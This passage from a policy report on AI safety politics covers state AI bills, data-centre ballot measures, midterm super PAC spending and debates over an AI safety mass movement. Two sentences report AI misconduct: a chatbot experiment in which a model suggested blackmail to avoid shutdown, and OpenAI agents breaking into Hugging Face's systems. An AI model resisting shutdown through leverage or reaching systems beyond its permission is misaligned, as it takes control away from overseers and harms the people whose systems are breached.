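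After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom appointed a group of experts co-led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill. The group's June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, and Wiener rewrote SB 53 to match. The advocates were largely the same, with Encode and an affiliate of the Economic Security Project sponsoring both bills. Anthropic now endorsed SB 53 outright. OpenAI and Meta preferred federal rules but fought SB 53 less hard than SB 1047, while some trade groups still opposed it.

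Both bills had public support, so that can't explain why one was vetoed and the other passed. SB 53's weaker text and the governor's own expert report are better explanations, and companies had less reason to resist a bill that mostly made them publish plans that several already had. But all of these things changed together, and two bills are too few to separate their effects. Advocates would not have got SB 53 without persisting after the veto, and they gave up audits and liability to get it.

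### New York and Colorado

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path, except that the governor changed the bill after the legislature passed it. Lawmakers passed the bill in June 2025, although the Software and Information Industry Association, a trade group, had urged them to withdraw it. That version would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

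Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, soon after Trump's executive order, on condition that legislators amend it the following year to bring it close to SB 53. The amendments removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The sponsors, Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores, kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and gained a state office to oversee developers. The super PAC network Leading the Future later opposed Bores in a congressional primary.

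Legislators and advocates therefore got the law passed, and Governor Hochul weakened it in the direction companies wanted. She signed it even though the president had just issued an executive order threatening states that had AI laws, which suggests that the order did not frighten every governor. But the version she signed was easier to defend, because companies already had to meet similar rules in California.

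Opponents of Colorado's 2024 AI law got it replaced before it took effect. The law aimed to stop AI from discriminating in decisions about matters such as housing, jobs and education. Governor Jared Polis signed it with public reservations, companies campaigned against it, and legislators postponed its start to June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department then sued. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

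The law would have taken effect if legislators had done nothing, which should have given its defenders the advantage, but its opponents got a new bill through both chambers. Most Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, but someone who wanted more regulation could still have doubted that this law would work. Company lobbying, the governor's doubts and the lawsuits all worked against the law. The lawsuits can't be the whole explanation, because legislators had delayed the law before xAI sued.

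### ControlAI in Britain

ControlAI has shown how quickly a few people can recruit politicians. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, staff member Leticia García Martínez describes briefing more than 70 parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had backed the group's statement, which warns that superintelligent AI would endanger national security and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation.

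Britain still has no frontier AI law. Labour promised one before winning the 2024 election, and the new government repeated the promise that July but then put off introducing a bill. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers were delaying partly to stay close to the Trump administration. They delayed despite public support for regulation. In a YouGov poll that ControlAI commissioned in January 2025, 87% of British adults supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, though the question didn't mention any drawbacks.

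A hundred supporters is also a small share of Parliament, whose two houses have roughly 1,400 members, and some of the people García Martínez briefed sit in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures. Signing a statement doesn't commit anyone to vote against the government. The nearly 50 Conservative MPs who won criminal penalties in the Online Safety Bill were a smaller group, but they had a bill to amend and threatened to rebel over it. ControlAI's supporters might become much more useful if ministers introduced a bill, since ControlAI would already know whom to ask for amendments.

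### Which force decided each case

The judgements below separate the people who seem to have decided each outcome from the part that majority opinion played.

| Measure | Outcome | Main force | Part played by majority opinion | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State law moratorium, July 2025 | Blocked | State officials, organised groups and four Republican senators | Made the moratorium harder to defend | High, but low on who changed Blackburn's mind |
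| Preemption in the defence bill, 2025 | Blocked | State officials and the need for Democratic votes | Similar | Medium |
| FRONTIER Act | Pending, with weaker preemption | Sponsors, state lawmakers and advocacy groups | Possibly some, through the midterms | Medium on the July changes, low on November's |
| SB 1047 | Vetoed | Newsom, under pressure from companies and investors | Not enough to prevent a veto | High on Newsom, medium on companies |
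| SB 53 | Passed in a milder form | Advocates passed it; experts and companies shaped it | Favourable, but no more so than in 2024 | Medium |
| RAISE Act | Passed, then weakened | Legislators passed it; Hochul and companies shaped it | No clear effect | Medium |
| Colorado's AI law | Replaced | Companies, Polis and possibly the lawsuits | Did not save the law | Medium, but low on which mattered most |
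| British frontier AI law | Not introduced | Ministers | Did not persuade them to act | High |

Tracing influence in this way probably understates the effect of majority opinion, because a politician who drops an unpopular idea before announcing it leaves no record, unlike a lobbyist who sends a letter. California's technology companies accepted a privacy law in 2018 because they expected to lose a vote that never took place, and similar calculations may have stopped some anti-regulation bills from being proposed. Much of the evidence about the moratorium also comes from people who wanted credit for defeating it.

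## What did the data centre fights and the 2026 midterms show?

Americans could not vote on the AI bills of 2025 and 2026, but residents of dozens of towns voted on data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, and nearly always chose limits. It is much harder to show that the issue decided seats in Congress, or that people who oppose a local data centre want safety rules for AI models.

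### How residents stopped projects

The main tracker of local opposition is Data Center Watch, a research group that sells reports on the political risks to data centre projects. Its early report *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* found at least 142 activist groups in 24 states. Over two years, local opposition had blocked projects worth $18 billion and delayed others worth $46 billion. Opponents mostly raised local concerns, such as higher utility bills, water use, noise, property values and the loss of green space.

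The number of groups then rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later, according to Fortune (2026), which cites the tracker. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) estimates that opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in those three months, roughly as much as in all of 2025. Growth slowed in the spring, and Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) gives a total of 843 groups for April to June.

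These sums overstate what opponents prevented. They combine delays with cancellations, and delays made up 72% of the total in the early report. And a developer whose project fails in one county may build in another. Tom's Hardware reports that the largest companies were expected to invest $745 billion in 2026, so the opposition has not stopped the industry from growing.

Local government is an easy place for opponents to block a project because they need to win over very few people. In April the commissioners of Coweta County, Georgia, voted 3–2 to rezone land for a data centre campus called Project Sail, according to CBS News Atlanta's *Coweta County data center referendum petition moves to special election* (2026). If one commissioner had switched sides, the rezoning for the $17 billion project would have failed.

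Many local governments did impose moratoriums on data centres. *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that councils in many parts of the state had paused construction before the November vote. Some governments acted before a developer had applied. Independence County, Arkansas, imposed a moratorium through 2031 because of its limited water supply, according to *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026). Statewide moratoriums were harder to pass. Legislators proposed them in 14 states in early 2026, and Maine's fell one House vote short.

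### What voters decided on 3 November

Voters favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local contests, according to a count by Ballotpedia, a website that tracks American elections (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*). They approved 27 measures against data centres and rejected 13 that supported them. Nine of the 40 results were only advisory.

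| What voters did | Measures | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Approved a full ban | 5 | Yes |
| Approved a partial ban, such as a ban on large facilities | 12 | Yes |
| Approved a six-month moratorium | 3 | Yes |
| Approved new rules on zoning, voter consent or financial guarantees | 5 | Yes |
| Rejected rezoning, a new land use or terms with a developer | 6 | Yes |
| Approved a statement against data centres | 2 | No |
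| Rejected a statement in favour of data centres | 7 | No |
| Rejected stricter reviews of large projects | 1 | Yes |

Other totals come from different lists or were taken at different points in the count. Late on election night, 33 restrictive measures had passed or were leading, with about a dozen uncounted, according to The Free Press Journal. That figure came from Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), a tracker that combined Ballotpedia's list with other lists and local reporting. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026) later reported 44 results against data centres and one in favour, with two still uncounted.

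NDTV Profit (2026) reports that 43 cities voted for restrictions. This number probably also comes from a longer list, since Ballotpedia's 40 results cover at most 37 places (four were separate votes on land in Wilmington, Ohio). Ballotpedia adds six earlier votes for the year up to 13 November, so McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, counts 46 of 47 results in favour of limits.

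Ohio held 21 of the 41 contests, and WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) lists unofficial results for each. The side favouring limits won between 53% and 87% of the vote, with a median of 77%. Piqua and Urbana both voted to ban large data centres. On the same day, Piqua's voters removed three city commissioners from office, and Urbana's removed their mayor.

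Even so, the bans will stop fewer data centres than the results suggest. WVXU expects most Ohio projects that already have permits or are under construction to go ahead. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) explains that state law often protects existing approvals. Many of the bans also apply only above a threshold, typically 25 megawatts of electrical demand, so they don't cover smaller data centres.

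The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review process for large developments by 325 to 105. Greenwood (2026) reports in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* that the proposal would not have affected the data centre already planned there, and that the mayor, who opposed the proposal, objected to treating the result as a simple referendum on data centres.

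### What the exit polls can show

In NBC's exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Other reports of the poll say the question also covered AI. The economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy ranked higher among voters' concerns. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that in the network's own exit poll, data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters but not the most crucial issue.

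People are often poor judges of why they made a choice. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers most often picked the pair furthest to the right, but none gave its position as a reason. Likewise, a voter who has backed Democrats for 30 years might call data centres "crucial" after hearing about them all autumn, even though the issue did not change their vote.

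Views on data centres didn't override party loyalty for most people. CBS News found that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area, yet Republicans still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

The national swing to the Democrats makes the effect even harder to isolate. According to Bonatesta, as of two days after the election Republicans had not gained seats in any state legislative chamber, even in states where data centres had hardly been an issue. Most of the prominent candidates who campaigned against data centres were Democrats, and many of them would therefore have won anyway.

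Suppose Democrats gained 8 points in districts with a data centre dispute and 7 points elsewhere. The disputes could explain about one point of the gain, even if every winning Democrat had campaigned on them. This comparison would be better evidence than a list of winners, though it would still need to account for other differences between the districts.

In Ohio, Democrat Sherrod Brown called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" in an advert and beat him by 50% to 45.1%, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott promised to make the state the "epicenter of AI development" but later announced a halt to new data centre permits. He lost to Gina Hinojosa, who promised a moratorium. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who now runs an AI safety group, told Nazzaro and Frazin that changing position earlier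 might have helped Abbott, but doubted that it would have saved him, given the size of the defeat.

There is some evidence that the issue helped Democrats. Researchers writing for Talking Points Memo (2026) surveyed 1,000 adults in August and found that 65% opposed data centres in their communities. Of these, 48% planned to vote for a Democrat for the House and 25% for a Republican. Opponents were more likely to favour Democrats even after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But anger at President Trump, who promoted data centres, could explain both the opposition and the preference for Democrats. Some people may also have turned against data centres because a candidate they already liked opposed them.

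The ballot measures avoid most of these problems because voters were deciding on data centres rather than a party. In Ohio, the median vote for limits was 27 points higher than Brown's statewide share. Unless the towns that voted were unusually Democratic, many Republicans must have supported the limits.

### What the super PACs bought

Two super PAC networks spent heavily on AI policy. Leading the Future wanted light federal regulation, and Public First wanted stricter rules. The table takes spending and results from NDTV Profit and the main donors from Scripps News (2026). In those results, two races where Leading the Future had backed a candidate were still undecided.

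| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman | Anthropic, which gave half the money |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 (85%) | 10 of 17 (59%) |

Leading the Future's better record doesn't show that it was more effective, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. If those 48 candidates had an average 85% chance of winning without its money, about 41 would have won anyway. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that both networks fought hard in several primaries but largely withdrew direct support in most general elections.

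Industry money could still fail in a difficult race. Building the Future, a super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future, spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. She lost, in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. Her defeat fits the national swing and is weak evidence about the influence of AI as an issue, though her Democratic opponent had promised more protection for children online.

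The networks backed opposite sides in the June primary for a New York House seat. Public First spent $15 million supporting Alex Bores, a sponsor of the state's RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him through an affiliate called Think Big, and Bores lost. More money therefore did not guarantee victory, even in a race the AI groups cared a great deal about. But this doesn't show that the $15 million was useless, since Bores might have lost by more without it. Groups may also spend most on candidates who are already in trouble.

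Leading the Future lost some of its own support as a result of the victory. According to NDTV Profit, Brockman abandoned a planned $25 million donation after many OpenAI employees objected. He had given the same amount earlier in the year. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself in October and ruled out giving again. The employees were a tiny group compared with the electorate, but OpenAI needed them, so they had influence over one of its leaders that ordinary voters didn't have.

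Industry advertising also did not guarantee candidates' loyalty. Scripps News found that money linked to Leading the Future had paid for television adverts, text messages and leaflets in 36 House and Senate races. In Florida the network spent more than $2 million on adverts for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship after backing state AI rules that the network's funders opposed.

Companies and their allies may have spent even more heavily against the local ballot measures. The campaign group Data Center Resistance claims that opponents of the measures outspent residents by about 100 to 1, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). The figure comes from one side and needs checking. If it is even roughly right, heavy spending did not make up for a lack of public support in these votes.

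Super PAC spending may still be effective if the aim is to prevent a law. A network that helps elect 41 members of Congress doesn't need all of them to agree with it, because a few well-placed members can delay or weaken a bill. After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out the Senate's 60-vote rule to supporters of regulation.

### Did a committed minority activate the majority?

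Small groups did give the majority its chance to vote. Byrne (2026), in *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers*, counted 38 measures in September, 31 of which residents had put on the ballot by petition. Conserve Ohio, a volunteer group, helped towns draft their measures. In Coweta County, residents forced a referendum, set for 12 January 2027, by collecting 11,065 valid signatures. That was only 94 more than they needed, so a few volunteers in car parks could decide whether a vote took place. In the earlier example of 1,000 voters, undecided people likewise became much more powerful once they faced a single question.

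It is less clear whether the volunteers changed many minds. About half of Annenberg's respondents already opposed nearby data centres in spring 2026, so many voters may have needed a chance to act on their views more than they needed persuading. The rise in opposition by summer suggests that some people were open to persuasion, but news coverage and rising electricity bills could have changed their minds as easily as local campaigning.

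In a statewide poll by Ohio Northern University in October, 57% supported legal restrictions and limits on the power that large data centres use, 20 points below the median vote for limits in the towns that voted in November. Local campaigners may have persuaded their neighbours, or they may have organised where opposition was already strongest, in which case their success is weaker evidence of persuasion. To tell which, researchers would need to compare these towns with similar ones that faced a project but had no organised group.

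A statewide vote would be a stronger test. Conserve Ohio is collecting signatures for a statewide ban on data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. One of its organisers estimated in November that it had about 150,000 signatures, according to WVXU's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026). The midterms showed that the cause was popular, but their high turnout raised the number of signatures needed from 413,387 to probably more than 459,000.

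Clarksville, Arkansas, shows that a persuadable majority can also vote in favour of a data centre. Residents submitted 425 signatures to force a vote on each of two ordinances, which offered bonds and tax relief for a $6.6 billion data centre. On 1 December about 65% of roughly 1,006 voters approved the financing (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). That leaves about 350 votes against, fewer than the signatures on either petition. Some people who signed must have stayed at home, changed their minds or wanted a vote without opposing the project.

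Serverfarm, the developer, had opened an office in Clarksville and given $150,000 to its schools. Debra Hobbs, who helped organise the petition, thought the spending had won people over. A state legislator who supported the project credited conversations with neighbours, the company and local officials. Construction had also begun before the vote, and the ballot concerned financing, not permission to build. Still, residents heard from a committed group on each side, and most of those who voted sided with the company.

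### Is opposition to data centres support for AI safety?

Most opponents of data centres probably aren't motivated by concerns about AI itself. In a survey reported in Talking Points Memo, opponents explained their views in their own words. 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs, while only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry. One person in that last group wanted AI "better regulated" and proven safe before large-scale use, but didn't specify which rules.

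Some of the campaigners do not oppose AI or data centres. Kristin Wade, who collected signatures in Coweta County, works in technology and thinks data centres are necessary. She objected to rezoning rural land for one and would have preferred it in an area already set aside for industry.

Opposition to data centres does overlap with concern about AI. CBS News found that voters who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed data centres in their communities, while those who thought AI would help society were more open to them. Steinhauser argues that the buildings have come to represent fears about job losses as well as energy prices. People can see a data centre but not an AI model, so they may use a vote on a data centre to object to AI.

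But a politician could satisfy many opponents without making AI models any safer. After the election, Infrastructure for America, an industry group, published a pledge that its members would cover their own power costs, use little water and invest in local communities, according to WVXU's *Ohio's midterm elections pushed back on data centers* (2026). Companies that kept every promise would remove several of the main objections but could still train a dangerous model. A local ban wouldn't prevent that either, because a company could train the model in another state. Many bans together might slow AI development by making computing power scarcer, but only if developers couldn't easily build elsewhere.

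The election may have helped frontier safety more through a few of its winners. NDTV Profit reports that Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote state AI laws, won House seats with Public First's support. Rutinel made his record on AI central to his campaign.

### What Congress has done since

The new Congress takes office in January 2027, so it has not yet passed or rejected anything. The outgoing House gained an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November. According to Lau and colleagues, it has two Democratic chairs, one Republican chair and more than two dozen members. It plans to help write AI bills and respond quickly when AI systems fail. A caucus can't pass a bill by itself, but it gives members a place to learn about AI. Work on the FRONTIER Act also continued.

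Democrats have not agreed on who should lead on AI. Hakeem Jeffries, the expected speaker, declined in October to rule out a special House panel, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against one to protect their own authority. In the Senate, Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI. Neither side of that argument can take much guidance from voters' anger about data centres.

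A spying scandal involving the head of the chipmaker Nvidia produced the strongest bipartisan push in November, adding momentum to attempts to tighten controls on chip exports to China through the annual defence bill. The Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, and Jeffries both supported adding chip restrictions to the bill, though no town had voted on the subject.

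## Should advocates of AI safety build a mass movement?

A popular movement would probably give AI safety advocates more power over companies and legislators, but they might not control its demands. Most people in the dispute accept both points and differ over which matters more. Among those who want a movement, some would welcome anyone with a grievance against AI companies, while others would organise only around a halt to frontier AI.

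### The movement so far

Protests about AI safety are small. On 28 February 2026, more than 300 people marched between the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta. PauseAI (2026), whose British branch helped organise the march, called it the largest protest ever held specifically about AI. *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (Tech Newsday, 2026) reported nearly 200 people at a March demonstration by a group called Stop the AI Race. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) reported about two dozen at a weekday rally in September.

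On 14 November, Stop the AI Race held rallies in about 20 cities. La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera* reports that about 150 people attended in San Francisco and, by an organiser's count, about 100 in Paris. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reports that "hundreds" marched in London that month.

These numbers are awkward for one of PauseAI's main arguments, which is that a shocking event will bring a sudden surge of support and that only an existing organisation can turn the surge into political pressure. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, which was the kind of event PauseAI had in mind, yet the San Francisco crowd in November was no larger than the one in March. PauseAI could answer that it was still too small to use the moment, since it had spent less than $600,000 in three years across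 more than 15 countries. But unless it says in advance how large it needs to be, no disappointing turnout could count against its argument.

PauseAI organizes volunteers and email campaigns as well as marches. It says that about 200 people apply to volunteer each month, and that one campaign by 12 of its national groups produced thousands of emails to representatives in 14 countries.

Some research also supports its preference for local groups over mass advertising. The sociologist Doug McAdam studied people who applied to join Freedom Summer, a dangerous civil rights campaign in Mississippi in 1964. Almost all of them believed in the cause. Those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in having friends who were going and some experience of activism. A video can persuade people to support a cause, but this study suggests it will rarely get them to do anything risky or demanding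 unless someone they know is doing it too.

### Can a movement change its demands?

Leicht argues that useful AI policy changes too quickly for a mass movement to keep up. People join a movement for a specific demand and judge its leaders by whether they win it, so leaders who switch to a better demand can look like traitors. A movement built a few years ago around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around rules for models trained with about 10<sup>25</sup> operations, would now be making an unworkable demand.

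Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because anyone could check whether fewer people were dying. Advocates of AI safety can't check their progress this way, since nobody can see whether the risk of extinction has fallen. Some apparent victories might even do harm. For example, a company might stop releasing its most advanced models but keep using them internally, where outsiders know less about them.

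PauseAI replies that a movement doesn't have to draft laws. The group asks for a pause under a binding treaty because crowds cannot rally behind a hedged list of policies, and it leaves the details to specialists. It also says it would support a better way of preventing catastrophe if one appeared.

Stop the AI Race has changed its demand once. In March it asked each leading company to pause if all the others did, and in November it asked Presidents Trump and Xi to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence. Turnout in San Francisco barely changed, so the switch doesn't seem to have split the group. But a mass movement of a million people would be much harder to redirect than a few hundred people who follow one founder.

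The nuclear freeze gives Leicht better support. When President Reagan proposed deep cuts in missiles, a freeze began to look like the less ambitious plan. Leicht's main example, the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, gives more mixed support. It united people with very different motives behind one policy. Leicht points out that UKIP, the party most associated with the cause, did badly after the 2016 referendum, but by then the campaign had won. Many of its voters also eventually moved to a new cause, since UKIP's former leader took Reform UK to about 14% of the vote in 2024, largely by campaigning on immigration.

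Laws also go out of date. California's SB 53 and the federal FRONTIER Act both use a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which a legislature may find harder to change than a campaign would. The speed of AI development is a reason to let a regulator update the rules, whoever asks for them.

### Would other causes take over?

Few people will join a movement because of complicated arguments about losing control of AI, so Leicht expects organisers to recruit through fears about jobs, the environment and big technology companies. Those causes are easier to campaign on, and he thinks they would come to dominate the movement, especially before a populist presidential election in 2028.

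Leicht gives an early example in another essay. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez took up AI safety and proposed a bill. He thinks their wing of the Democratic Party would have turned against AI anyway, because the subject fits its wider case against unaccountable corporations. Safety advocates sped this up, but he thinks all they got was an incoherent bill with almost no chance of passing.

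Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing alliances at the advocacy group Humans First, thinks staying out of politics would be worse. He told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI one way or another and that organised groups will shape the result. If the safety community avoids politics, he said, "its concerns will be left out". He also thinks safety advocates can never match the industry's money and influence on their own, and that the people AI already affects will fight hardest.

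John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, cares most about extinction but wants to bring people to the issue by "side roads". The article in Transformer gives the example of a family in Ohio. The father worries about AI at his office, a data centre is going up behind the school, and nobody knows what the teenager is doing on ChatGPT. These concerns, rather than extinction, give the family reasons to join. Surveys support Sherman's approach, since extinction came last in both large tests of messages about AI harms. Because it ranks so low, advocates focused on extinction have less to lose from campaigning alongside other causes.

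But a group that joins a coalition can't be sure its partners will insist on its demands. Suppose that 1,000 organised voters in a district want action on AI, 900 because of jobs and electricity bills and 100 because of extinction. A candidate who offers retraining and cheaper power can win the 900 and ignore the rest. The 100 gain from the alliance only if the 900 refuse any deal that leaves out extinction. In the moratorium fight, Senator Blackburn was briefly ready to settle once she thought the deal protected children and musicians.

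Some partners have at least endorsed the same declaration on AI. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, its supporters include the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Sanders, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, trade unions and a conservative think tank. One of its principles, "Keeping Humans In Charge", is broad enough to endorse without giving anything up. These partners would face a harder test if a union had to choose whether to oppose a good jobs bill because it did nothing about dangerous models.

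A broad coalition can also put off the people who care most. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026) describes the February march in London, which PauseAI organised with groups that campaign on present harms. Its writer joined the march believing that superintelligence would kill everyone, but was otherwise optimistic about AI. The writer took worries about deepfakes and job losses seriously but dismissed those about water use as "dumb". PauseAI reports that at a meeting afterwards, people who had come because of present harms ended up supporting a pause. However, this is the organisers' own account, and people willing to march with PauseAI were probably open to its argument already.

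Cathy Rogers of the Social Change Lab told Transformer that the climate movement holds together despite many disagreements because its members share the goal of slowing and reversing warming. She was unsure whether groups concerned with AI could agree on an equivalent goal. A screenwriter who wants contract terms on AI, a resident who wants a data centre moved and a researcher who fears extinction could each get what they want without the other two.

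### Saying what one believes

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would rather advocates lead with the risk of extinction. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares urges people, including those who work in policy, to say what they believe about the danger "loudly and often". He argues that listeners take their cue from the speaker, so people who seem embarrassed to mention extinction make it seem an embarrassing thing to believe, and those who treat it as a serious threat are more likely to be taken seriously. He also suspects that many advocates mistake their own discomfort for evidence that the audience would react badly.

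Plain speech about death attracts attention. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI, told an audience in Berkeley about one that flopped at first. It described an experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in the research paper, and the video reached 10 million views, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. But clicking on a video takes much less commitment than joining a campaign, and an alarming title can make an honest argument seem deceptive.

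Candour has another advantage, however many people it recruits. If advocates who fear extinction campaign only on jobs, opponents can fairly accuse them of hiding their real motive. PauseAI tries to avoid this with its campaign "AI is not just coming for your job", which begins with employment and openly moves on to catastrophe.

Expert disagreement is a problem for Soares's advice. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that most experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species, and the median researcher in the 2023 survey put the risk at only 5%. A speaker who presents near-certain extinction as obvious will lose credibility with anyone who looks this up. But saying "I think this will probably kill us, and many experts think I'm wrong" is also candid and gives opponents less to expose.

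### Does funding make real support look fake?

Leicht thinks organisers could damage the public support AI safety already has. In his view, a few thousand callers matter only as evidence of the wider public mood, and callers recruited by a donor are not evidence of it.

Suppose a senator thinks there is a 20% chance that voters in the state care about an AI bill. If they care, there is a 50% chance that the office will receive 200 calls in a day, and if they don't, the chance is 5%. After 200 calls, the senator should raise the estimate to

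(0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 71%

Now suppose a well-funded group can produce 200 calls half the time whether or not other voters care. The 0.05 becomes 0.5, the answer falls back to 20%, and the senator learns nothing from the calls. In practice, organisers find callers more easily where people are already worried, so the calls would still be some evidence of wider concern.

Opponents make this accusation. *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Eastman, 2026) applied it to the September protests. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' dislike of AI. Leicht reports that senior officials in the Trump administration already track who funds AI safety groups and readily dismiss advice from groups with major donors in the field.

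The movement pays for some of its reach. ControlAI's own videos drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single video it paid another channel to make drew 1.6 million. The Future of Life Institute planned to spend $100,000 a month on people who make videos and posts about AI safety. This is less true of PauseAI, which relies mainly on volunteers.

It's not clear how much this matters. Leicht's account of the administration suggests that the accusation works on officials who already oppose regulation, but nobody seems to have tested it on undecided legislators. Groups can also produce evidence that is harder to dismiss. PauseAI's French branch has only a little over a hundred paying members, but a donor can't easily fake those. The local votes on data centres are more convincing still, because voters fill in the ballots themselves, even if a campaign has paid for adverts.

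### Do radicals help or hurt moderates?

On 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside the company's headquarters. According to Transformer, he had posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat forum over about two years. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Even so, industry figures including Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed the language of "doomers".

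An advocate can quickly lose a job over such language, as Sherman did. The Center for AI Safety had employed him for a little over two weeks when clips surfaced in which he called burning down AI laboratories the "proper reaction" to the AI race. The centre parted ways with him, and he said he regretted the words.

Such episodes could hurt moderates by association or help them by making them look reasonable. Both are called radical flank effects, and experiments have found each. In six experiments by Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, people identified less with a cause after reading about protesters who harmed others or caused severe disruption. The movements studied included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump.

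Two of the same researchers later studied how a radical group affects support for a moderate group in the same movement. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people in total, one about animal rights and one about the climate. Participants who read about a moderate group alongside a radical one supported the moderates more than other participants did, although the description of the moderates was the same. Radical tactics, such as destroying property, produced this effect, but radical demands did not. Next to a group that used such tactics, the moderates seemed less extreme and easier to identify with.

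These results are compatible, because a violent act can lower sympathy for the people who commit it while raising the standing of a group that plainly had no part in it. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues found each half of this pattern separately in *The Radical Flank*, which used invented newspaper articles about protests. In a British experiment with 485 people, about a university cutting back its sustainable catering, a radical wing increased support for the moderates. In an American experiment with 455 people, about fracking, it reduced support for the radicals and left support for the moderates unchanged.

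Outside the laboratory, Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after the group Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25, London's orbital motorway, in November 2022. Over two weeks, people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also came to identify more with Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, and to support it more. The study had no comparison group of people who missed the news, and a United Nations climate conference was under way at the time, so the protest may not explain the whole change. Brent Simpson worked on both this study and the 2022 experiments, and the Social Change Lab, which has ties to climate activists, also took part, so a replication by a separate team would be useful.

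None of this research is about AI, and in every study people could easily tell the moderates from the radicals. Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates when the two are easy to tell apart, but doubts that they are in AI safety. Few voters can distinguish one AI safety group from another, and many of the groups share donors. An attack on a named man's home may also anger people more than a blocked road does.

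PauseAI has tried to make the distinction clearer. It forbids illegal activity, refuses to ally with anyone who advocates violence, and can withdraw its name from a local branch that breaks the rules. But it could not stop a stranger from joining its chat forum.

### Would a movement divide the parties?

Felix De Simone of PauseAI US, who began his career in environmental policy, told Transformer that AI safety must "at all costs" avoid a partisan split like the one over climate change. His group accepts people worried about AI for any reason, provided they agree with its proposed solutions.

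Voters may split along party lines whatever the protesters do, because they may follow their party's leaders. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy told The Philadelphia Inquirer that policymakers now treat AI safety as a side to join or, in the administration's case, to resist. She blames the money going to both camps. The gap between Democrats and Republicans on the speed of AI in September's poll opened while the protest movement was still tiny, so protesters can hardly be its main cause.

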